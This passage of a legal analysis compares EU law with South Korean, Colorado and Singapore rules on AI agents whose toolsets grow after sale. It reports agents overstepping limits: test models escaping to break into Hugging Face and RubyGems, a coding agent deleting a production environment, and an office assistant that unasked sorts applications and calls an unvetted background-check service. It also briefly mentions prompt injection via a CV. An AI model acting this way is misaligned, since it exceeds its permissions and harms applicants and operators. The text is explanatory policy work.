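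The result may therefore differ between models in the same incident. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, testing it was not testing "prior to" marketing, and the systemic-risk duties applied. Pistillo notes that the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so a poorly contained test could count against the provider once the model is on sale. The Act is weakest for a model that never leaves the company, because it would apply only if something like Pistillo's argument about internal use succeeds. OpenAI's statement about its internal-only model is therefore legally important.

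Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable. An incident involving only unreleased research models would be one of the harder cases. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report the RubyGems incident. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report RubyGems. The Commission evidently thinks the Act covers at least some escapes from testing, but no court has ruled on this.

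Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Who enforces which rules?

The division of responsibility depends on whether the problem lies in a model or a system, and on who made both:

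| Subject | Supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the model's maker | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| Other systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| Outside customers that deploy any of these systems | National market surveillance authorities |

*Article 88* of the EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, and the Commission entrusts the work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs help with a model can ask the Commission to use its powers. If the office assistant's vendor rents a model from another company, the national authority can investigate the assistant but has to go through the Commission to investigate the model.

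The duties in Chapter V applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before that date. The duties already applied, but the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before it had the power to impose fines.

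The original EU AI Act let the AI Office supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and the Digital Omnibus expanded that role. *Article 75a* gives the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems within its competence. Under *Article 75c*, the Office can find a provider in breach or, if it has no grounds to do so, formally close the case. The same article gives it five years to enforce a final decision.

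The procedure for these cases was still in draft in November. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on access to the case file and on limitation periods. It calls for equal treatment of the parties on time limits, and for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That protection could matter a great deal for agents, because a tool's operator may hold the only record of what an agent did with the tool, and may also depend on the agent's maker for business.

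Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Anthropic's review alone covered 141,006 test runs. If the 36 staff split those runs equally and spent five minutes on each, checking this one company's review would take each person about 326 hours, or roughly eight working weeks. In practice they would sample the runs or use software, but either would require the company's cooperation.

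The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the Scientific Panel's 60 members. A simple majority of them can issue an alert about a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office can then request information, evaluate the model and ask for corrective measures, and the Commission may designate the model as posing systemic risk.

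### Are these powers enough?

The Commission thinks the EU's existing rules are enough. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development so that safety research could catch up. Asked about this, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that makers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. On this view, the Act already covers the period in which the incidents happened, and the AI Office can escalate from asking questions to removing a model from the market.

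Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more political support, money and technical expertise. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how those powers apply to models still in testing, since the Act is product legislation built around putting things on the market.

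Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin objects that a provider can respond to an order by shutting down one model and switching to another. This is a serious problem for the power to recall a model, which also achieves little if the model was never on sale. A fine avoids this problem because it depends on the company's turnover, but the Commission must first establish that the company breached a duty. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which preventive measures they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its maker has fixed the problem. Limiting the model's tools in this way would address the danger more directly than a recall.

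The most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, which would remain a problem even if the Commission won the argument over scope. An open letter from The Future Society and other organisations, which Uuk summarises, raises this problem and urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. The public learned of Anthropic's six problematic runs only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. The AI Office can now demand such records, but it has to know there is something to ask about.

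## Do other EU laws fill the gaps?

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend largely on what a vendor has written about its product. Other EU laws have different triggers, so they can cover an agent that escapes the high-risk class. The law firm Steptoe describes a layered and overlapping set of rules, some of them specific to sectors such as finance. The five in this table apply most widely:

| Law | Trigger | Who has the main duties | Record or assessment | Gap it closes for an open toolset |
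| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Handling personal data | The controller, here the employer | Record of processing, plus an impact assessment for risky uses | Applies even if the vendor excludes hiring, and limits what new tools may receive |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Selling connected software or devices | The manufacturer | Security risk assessment | Covers the security of agents that are not high-risk |
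| General Product Safety Regulation | Selling a consumer product | The manufacturer | Risk analysis | Probably none for pure software |
| Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes certain kinds of damage | The manufacturer | None in advance, but courts can order disclosure | Makes vendors answer for some abilities gained after sale |
| Consumer law | A trader deals with a consumer | The trader | Mainly information for the buyer | Few, because it assumes a human buyer |

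### Data protection

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which treats an agent as a means that the controller has chosen, so the controller stays responsible however autonomously the agent works. The guidance suggests starting with how the law would treat a person doing the same job. If an agent books staff travel, the controller can first consider the rules for an office assistant or an outside travel agency, and then account for what is different about an agent, such as its memory.

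This closes a gap in the shared-inbox example, where the AI Act may have left nobody responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer invited the job applications and was the controller of the data in them, so it is responsible for what its software did with that data.

The guidance also explains how to treat the outside services that an agent calls:

- A service that supplies opening hours or share prices, and cannot link the request to a user, has no role under data-protection law.
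- A service that receives personal data to do a job for the controller is normally a processor, which must follow the controller's instructions.
- A service that supplies personal data from its own records is normally a separate controller.

The background-check service receives names from the employer and returns convictions from its own records. It is probably a controller for those records. Whether it is also a controller for the names depends on what it may do with them afterwards.

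In either case, the employer has work to do before the assistant sends any names. The AEPD expects controllers to map the flow of data, identify each third party's role, review its terms and tell people about additional recipients. The GDPR also requires a contract with any processor. The employer can't do all this if the assistant sends names to a service a minute after finding it. The AEPD therefore recommends a catalogue of approved services, which employers can use as a whitelist for each kind of task. Current law pushes employers towards a closed list of tools for handling personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

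The check may also have been unlawful under Article 10 of the GDPR, which generally allows an employer to process data on criminal convictions only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. The assistant had no evident way to determine whether such a law existed.

The AEPD also endorses a minimum safeguard adapted from browser security, the "Rule of 2". Without human supervision, an agent should never do all three of these things: process unvetted input, access sensitive information and act automatically. The office assistant does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, holds other applicants' data and sends emails. The employer could fix this by requiring a person to approve outgoing messages and tool calls. The rule suits an open toolset because the employer can apply it without knowing which tools the agent will find. But like other limits on access, it does not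 control how the agent judges people.

### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Nannini and colleagues list this right among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. An employer that relies on consent or a contract must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

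In the recruitment example, nobody at the employer looked at the 195 applicants the assistant passed over. Recital 71 of the GDPR lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects. The employer would struggle to argue that automation was necessary, since a person could read 200 CVs in about two working days.

A quick approval by the manager would probably not solve the problem. The AEPD looks for effective human supervision by someone with the authority to change the result, suitable training, independence from pressure, the necessary information and enough time for each decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The employer could therefore be in breach if the manager simply follows the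 assistant's ranking.

According to the AEPD, agents do not always need a data protection impact assessment, but Article 35 of the GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. That would cover regular use of the assistant for hiring. The assessment is the closest equivalent to a conformity assessment for an agent that is not high-risk. Its main weakness is that the employer must do it, with less information than the vendor has. An employer that does not realise its staff are using the assistant for hiring will not do one.

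### Full logs and little data

The GDPR requires controllers to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than necessary, but an investigator would prefer a complete record. The AEPD recognises that logs make an agent's actions traceable but can also become "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use it. This risk grows when one model serves many tasks, because its log can collect personal information from all of them.

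The AEPD proposes keeping separate records. The model's log would record each request's source and type, but not its content. The controller would keep a fuller record for each kind of task, with pseudonyms where possible and fixed deletion dates. For the vacancy, the model maker would keep no CVs, and the employer would keep one restricted file for as long as rejected applicants could bring a claim.

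This is a sensible compromise, and it is compatible with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems. The drawback is that the model maker may not have a copy of the log to check against if the employer loses or alters its own.

People's rights to access and correct their data extend to an agent's memory and logs. The applicant whom the assistant confused with another woman could therefore ask for her file, find the conviction wrongly attributed to her and have the employer correct the record. But the right of access covers only what the employer has kept, so she may learn very little if the log is sparse.

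Regulators have begun to warn about agents' access to private data. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority has advised users not to give agents permanent permissions and to review the agents' memory and history. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced on 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages reached through agents and similar tools. It pointed out that people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages. Someone who emails a job application to a shared inbox is also unlikely to know that an agent can read it.

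### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements" whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network. The European Commission explains that these products include apps and computer programs as well as devices. An agent that a customer installs would normally qualify, even if it is not high-risk under the AI Act. An agent that customers reach only through a website may not, because the law covers remote processing mainly as part of a product.

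The manufacturer must assess the security risks, limit the ways attackers can get in, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. It must also design the product to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions, although users can opt out. For an installed agent outside the high-risk class, this recording duty is the closest equivalent to Article 12 of the AI Act, but it covers security events, not the reasons for rejecting an applicant.

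Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 clarifies when remote data processing and open-source software fall within the law.

For an open toolset, the law works best against attacks. If a prompt injection in a CV makes the assistant send out other people's data, the vendor may have a vulnerability to fix. The manufacturer must also take care when it integrates other companies' components, but this duty does not clearly extend to a service that the agent finds by itself. The law does little about harm from normal operation, because a script that takes ten points off for a career gap can still be secure.

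Agents can also affect the security of other products. Nannini and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act becomes relevant when a coding agent's output goes into a product the law covers. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in essential or important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks and report incidents. Steptoe advises that these organisations may need to include agents in that work.

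### General product safety

The General Product Safety Regulation might be a fallback for an agent that no other safety law covers. It requires consumer products to be safe and lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors to consider.

But the regulation probably does not cover pure software. It defines a product as an "item", without mentioning software, and takes into account how things not built into a product can change the way it works. That fits an app that controls a heater better than an app sold alone. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems "related to products", which also suggests that the AI system must relate to some other product. A court could still read "item" more broadly. Even then, the regulation protects consumers' health and safety, so it would not help with an unfair shortlist.

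### Liability for defective products

The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly covers software. It lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, but they still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand can be liable.

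The directive deals with changes after sale more directly than the AI Act. To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises. Suppose a home agent connects to a new heater control, misreads the temperature scale and starts a fire. The vendor could not defend itself simply by pointing out that the agent had no access to heaters when sold.

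The vendor's responsibility for the heater control is more limited. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective component made by someone else, but only if the component was within the manufacturer's control. According to recital 18, merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent to it. For most tools in an open toolset, the vendor only makes the connection possible. The family would therefore have to show that the agent itself was defective, for example because it operated unfamiliar heating equipment without asking anyone.

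Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arose after the sale, but this defence is weaker for software. A manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Liability can pass to another person or company that modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control (EUbusiness).

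The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about a complicated product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that courts must be able to order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help someone harmed by an agent whose behaviour nobody can reproduce. But a company has to disclose only the evidence it has, so the directive does not itself require companies to keep good logs.

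A manufacturer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Vendors are likely to use this defence when agents behave unexpectedly. It should be weak where the danger is already well known, such as an agent relying on a bad tool, and stronger for a new kind of interaction. Its availability also varies by country. Germany is keeping it, except for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

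The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Member states have until 9 December to adopt national laws, and many were running late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. In October the Bundestag adopted Germany's law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Where a national law is missing, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

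For rejected applicants, the kinds of damage the directive covers matter more than the date. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with some exclusions for professional property and data. Neither financial loss alone nor discrimination alone is enough for a claim. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The directive would not change that, nor would it compensate most of the 195 applicants.

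### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have been more useful to applicants. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law and could have covered harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. Applicants would still have had to prove fault and damage.

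The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. The agent incidents of 2026 revived the debate, and in October members of the European Parliament argued over liability rules in a plenary session (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members see gaps in protection for people and businesses when AI companies' experiments go wrong (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

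The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. That is a fair reason to be cautious about adding safety duties, but it is a weaker argument against liability rules, because the Act lets authorities fine companies without giving injured people a right to compensation.

### Consumer law

CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, argues that consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase. Traders must present information to suit limited human attention, and buyers must explicitly acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay. It is unsettled whether an agent can give that acknowledgement for them. When an agent buys directly through another company's software, there may be no screen to display the required information.

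The law also protects people from manipulative website design but gives their agents no equivalent protection. If an agent buys the wrong product, existing rules leave it largely unclear how the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader should share the loss. Busch wants lawmakers to clarify when such contracts are valid, and wants companies to build information, consent and redress into the protocols that agents use. That could work with an open toolset, because any shop's tool could follow the same protocol. It would not affect the recruitment example, where nobody is acting as a consumer.

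### The recruitment example

Suppose the vendor has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, so it has no high-risk duties under the AI Act, but the employer uses the assistant to fill the vacancy anyway. The employer may then have become a provider under the AI Act, and it is certainly a controller under the GDPR.

The woman with the incorrect conviction on her file has the best case. The employer had to take reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, and it may have had no right to look for convictions. She can have the record corrected, contest the automated decision and claim compensation for damage caused by a GDPR breach. But correcting the record will not get her the interview if the job has already been filled.

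The applicant who lost ten points for a career gap may also have a discrimination claim, because such a rule is likely to disadvantage women more often than men. Under EU equality law, she can shift the burden of proof to the employer if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but she may not know that a script scored her CV. The GDPR entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which could reveal the deduction if the employer kept the script.

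None of these laws requires the vendor to test, before the sale, whether a general assistant ranks people fairly, though the employer's impact assessment comes closest. They also don't require an independent check of a new tool before an agent first relies on it, or a reference number shared across companies' logs. An applicant whose only loss was a fair chance at the job must still show that somebody broke the law before she can claim compensation.

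## How do other countries' rules apply to agents?

Under the EU's AI Act, much depends on what a vendor has written about its product. The employer with the vacancy would face different tests elsewhere. How South Korea's law applies depends on the field in which the assistant works, Colorado's on the decision it influences, and Singapore's framework on the organisation that deploys it. Giving the assistant a new tool need not change any of these, so such rules might suit an open-ended toolset better than rules about products. But none of them requires the formal conformity assessment that a high-risk system needs in the EU.

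### What is in force in December 2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes further amendments on matters such as public procurement, due on 21 July.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that month, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that a pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay the new law. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws.

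Singapore's rules are voluntary, but they are the only ones discussed here that were written for agents. The government launched them in January, and the current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The main US federal counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary and covers AI in general.

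| | South Korea | Colorado | Singapore | NIST framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force, but no fines for at least the first year | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What brings an agent within the rule? | Use in a listed area, such as hiring, with a potentially significant impact | Output that materially influences a listed kind of decision about a person | An organisation's choice to deploy an agent | An organisation's choice to adopt the framework |
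| Who answers for it? | Developers, and businesses that offer products or services using their AI | The deployer, plus the developer if it offered the system for such decisions | The deploying organisation and the people it puts in charge | The organisation |
| What must they assess before use? | Risks, under a risk-management plan | Nothing | Risks, then the agent's whole workflow, including tool calls | Risks, and whether to go ahead |
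| What must they do after a change? | Keep the plan up to date; a buyer that greatly changes the system needs its own plan | The developer tells deployers about material updates | Review the change in proportion to its risk | Reassess known risks regularly |
| What records must they keep? | Evidence of the measures taken, for five years | Records that show compliance, for three years | Logs of the agent's actions | Documents on risks and impacts |

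The entries for Singapore and NIST are recommendations.

### South Korea: the field of use

The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in CSET's English translation, defines high-impact AI as a system that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the listed areas. One of these areas is judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments".

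The definition of high-impact AI refers to how a system is used, not how the vendor describes it. Once the office assistant ranks job applicants, it seems to meet the definition, even if the vendor's documents rule out hiring. But the main duties, in Article 34, apply to businesses that provide high-impact AI or products or services that use it. A vendor of a general office tool could argue that it never provided high-impact AI. If that argument were accepted, the tool's stated purpose would matter. A business that is unsure can ask the government to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

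The law divides businesses into developers, which make and provide AI, and "AI-using business operators", which use a developer's AI to provide their own products or services. The Ministry of Science and ICT's non-binding guideline on the duties of high-impact operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, explains that a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system becomes that system's developer. If the assistant's vendor sold it for use in hiring, the vendor could not leave the duties to the model's maker.

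The employer's position is less clear. It provides no AI service to anyone, so under the definition it looks like only a user. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) reports that a media company is similarly a user, not an operator, if it only uses AI output in its own content. On that reading, the advance notice required by Article 31 would go to the employer, and the 200 applicants would be "affected persons" under the law. However, according to the ministry's guideline, a business that buys a system and "simply operates" it must have a risk-management plan. When the decree was still a draft, CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the law used the term for AI businesses too broadly and inconsistently.

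An operator under Article 34 must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- have a way to explain results and the main criteria behind them, as far as is technically possible;
- protect users;
- have people supervise the system;
- document all of this.

It must also publish the main points, including the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. An applicant who heard nothing would at least know whom to contact, but only if the employer or the vendor had recognised the assistant as high-impact.

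Under the decree, an AI-using operator can rely on the developer's measures for the first three duties unless it makes a "major functional change", such as markedly altering the system's purpose. Either way, it must handle supervision and documentation itself. According to the ministry, a change is major if the system is no longer recognisably the same AI when its performance, safety, purpose, field of use and reliability are considered together.

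This is a much higher threshold than the EU's, under which an unplanned change that affects compliance can be enough. Connecting one background-check service would hardly make the assistant a different product, even if the service ruled out six people. Using a meeting assistant to choose employees would probably be a major change, because it changes the assistant's purpose. If the employer counts as an operator, it would then need its own plans. It could ask the vendor for the material it needs, but the vendor only has to make an effort to cooperate.

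The five-year record is also of limited use to an investigator. It covers the measures an operator took and the evidence for them, so it might show that the employer had a policy on outside tools, but not which names the assistant sent to the background-check service. The guideline does suggest using logs to explain a decision to a user who objects, which implies that some logs exist.

Nobody yet knows how strictly the government will interpret these rules. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported in January that a guidance period of at least a year would precede any fines. During that period, officials will open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. An unfair shortlist might involve a human rights violation, but the ministry would first have to learn of it.

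### Colorado: the decision

Colorado's law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision about a person. The decision must concern one of seven areas, including employment, housing, lending and health care. The influence is material only if the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

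The scoring script and the background check would both meet this test. Scheduling interviews would not, because the law excludes routine scheduling and communicating decisions. The result for each step is close to the EU's, but the reasoning differs. In Colorado, it does not matter whether the assistant used a tool from the original list, one it wrote itself or one it had just found.

The vendor's disclaimer also does not easily remove the employer's duties. The law excludes technology that communicates with people in natural language to give them information or generate content. This exclusion applies only if an acceptable use policy forbids using the content in consequential decisions and the technology is not "configured, or intended by a person" for such decisions. That wording is not limited to the vendor, so an employer that intends to use the assistant for hiring probably cannot rely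 on the exclusion.

The shared-inbox example, in which the assistant sorted 60 job applications unasked, is harder. Nobody intended it to make hiring decisions, and the vendor's policy forbade them. The best argument against applying the exclusion is that it seems to be written for chatbots, and an agent that archives 52 applications has done more than generate content. If that argument succeeds, the assistant's actions make the employer a deployer, with duties towards applicants, even though the employer doesn't know the assistant made a decision.

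Those duties mostly require disclosure. The deployer must give notice before it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask for the system's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also have incorrect data corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system.

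All 195 rejected applicants would therefore hear from the employer. The woman whose file wrongly includes another person's conviction could learn that a background-check service was one of the sources, correct the record and ask for a review. If all 195 asked for reviews, these could take almost as long as reading every CV by hand, and the employer might call that commercially unreasonable.

The law does not expressly require a log of tool calls. For three years after the decision, the deployer must keep the records "reasonably necessary" to show that it complied, such as version numbers and changelogs. A version number gives little information about an agent with an open toolset, since two copies of the same version can have different tools. But an employer that must name its data sources on request needs a record of which services the assistant called, so the duty to explain arguably requires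 it to keep a log.

Developers have lighter duties. They must tell deployers about the system's known limitations, its training data and how to monitor it, but only if they offered it for consequential decisions. They must also notify deployers of material updates, which include changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect results. Replacing the assistant's model would normally count as a material update. A tool that the assistant connects by itself is not obviously an update by the developer. No change triggers a new assessment.

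Colorado's law is also clearer than the EU's about companies whose tools an agent finds while running. A company that makes a component is not a developer if someone integrates it into a covered system without the company's "actual knowledge". The background-check operator would therefore not count as a developer, because it did not know that an AI system was choosing between applicants. This is fair to the operator, but it leaves the employer to explain a result that it may not be able to check.

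The law divides fault for discrimination between developer and deployer according to each party's share in the violation, and it voids most contract terms that would shift that share. A vendor that sells to recruiters therefore cannot make the employer pay for bias the vendor caused. Vendors are not liable under these rules for discrimination from a use they never offered, so they still benefit from excluding hiring, as they do in the EU. But here the exclusion does not make the employer the equivalent of a provider. The employer would probably remain a deployer under an exemption for companies that develop and use a system internally.

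Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give companies 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing it, if a fix is possible. The law gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, which suggests it expected few cases. The attorney general must also adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January, and may further define "materially influence".

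### Singapore: the organisation

Under Singapore's framework, an organisation that wants to deploy an agent, whether it built or bought it, starts by assessing how much harm the agent could do and how likely that harm is. The framework has no list of sensitive uses. Its risk factors include whether the agent can write data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, and whether it can reach outside systems. These factors depend on the agent's tools and permissions, so the assessment changes when the toolset does.

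The framework then recommends limiting what the agent can reach. IMDA prefers controls enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, and suggests letting an agent connect only to approved tool servers. An agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department, and no more authority than the person it acts for. If the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default. Under that rule, the assistant's connection to the background-check service at 10:05 would have failed, and someone would have had to decide whether to allow it.

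Before deployment, the organisation should test whether the agent calls the right tools, with the right inputs and in the right order, and repeat the tests because results vary. After deployment, changes trigger a review in proportion to their risk. A reworded prompt might need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full review. Unlike the other rules compared here, the framework names "tool modifications" as a possible trigger. It also recommends logging the agent's actions in a form that nobody can delete, but sets no retention period.

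In two of the framework's case studies, an agent's toolset can grow only after someone has approved the addition. GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave its staff coding agents in October 2025 but did not let the agents connect to outside tool servers. It started to add approved servers, one at a time, only in a second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5. Tencent's coding agent checks whether the user trusts a new tool server the first time it connects.

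X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, has humans approve shortlists and final selections. It also trains recruiters to notice when an agent has misread an unusual career path, as happened when one applicant lost ten points for a career gap.

These are companies' accounts of their own methods, and they contain little evidence on whether the methods work. A test by Google and several Singapore agencies is more informative. The testers had an agent fill in applications for social assistance and checked whether it left out irrelevant personal details. In a significant number of cases it included them. Judging by its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it was given. An employer could run a similar test, before any real applicant is involved, to check whether its assistant sends outside services more data than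 they need.

The framework's weakness is that the organisation itself decides, after taking precautions, whether the remaining risk is "of a tolerable level". In hiring, much of that risk falls on applicants, who have no say in the decision. The framework gives them no right to an explanation. It is also not binding, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule, although other laws still apply to the company.

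### US federal guidance

The NIST framework is similar but more general. The Korean ministry modelled its own guideline on it and says it covers every type of AI system over its whole life. In the ministry's summary, an organisation documents risks from design onwards, decides whether to deploy the system, and regularly reassesses the risks it has found. It should also have a way to replace or deactivate a system that produces unintended results. An employer could apply this to an agent, but would have to work out for itself what to reassess when the agent gains a tool.

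US banking regulators, by contrast, have excluded agents from their guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to manage the models they rely on. The guidance assumes that a model has a version, an owner, a test result and an approval. Akhtyamov, whose simulated credit agent was meant to preserve these features, reports that regulators replaced the old guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI models.

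A bank can therefore use this document to look up how to test and approve a change to a conventional scoring formula, but the document doesn't cover a new scoring script written by the bank's agent. Leaving agents out may be more sensible than applying a process that assumes a stable model, but each bank has to design its own controls until the regulators issue something that covers agents.

Other laws still apply to the agent despite the exclusion. If the agent materially influenced a loan decision in Colorado, the state's new law would cover that decision from January, regardless of how the agent had reached it. A bank that already sends the notices required by federal lending law would not need to send a second one if its notice also met Colorado's requirements.

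### Do these rules cope better with new tools?

One important advantage of a rule about decisions, such as Colorado's, is that new tools do not change what triggers it. Ranking job applicants is a hiring decision whatever software does the ranking. Colorado therefore does not have to decide whether a new tool is part of the product, or whether ten small changes add up to a large one. The EU's rules are least clear on those two questions.

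Such a rule, however, covers only the listed decisions. Colorado's law would have required nothing of Amazon when its coding agent deleted a live production environment, or of OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because neither incident involved a listed decision such as refusing someone a job or a loan. Singapore's framework is broader because it covers irreversible actions and access to outside systems in any field.

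Most of the protections in Colorado's law also come after the harm. An applicant can correct a record within weeks, but nobody has to test the assistant before it reads her CV. This was a political choice. The 2024 law required impact assessments, and the legislature dropped them after complaints about overregulation, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) recounts. A law triggered by decisions, like Colorado's, could still require a test before use, although the test would face the same difficulty as in the EU with tools that nobody has seen yet.

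Rules about organisations fit agents with open-ended toolsets best, because they call for continuing supervision rather than a one-time assessment of a finished product. They also assign that supervision to the employer, which decides what the agent may connect to. But the employer knows little about how the model behaves, and Singapore's framework can only advise it to demand information from the vendor or limit what it uses the agent for. The EU's AI Act can compel a vendor to document and test a high-risk system, and an authority can check whether it did.

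In Colorado, the applicant with the career gap could learn that a system had scored her, but the right to correct data does not extend to scores, so her only remedy under the new law would be to ask for a human review. An employer that followed Singapore's advice might have noticed the ten-point deduction in testing and removed it before she applied. If the employer did not follow the advice, she would have no remedy under Singapore's framework.

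## What do legal scholars propose?

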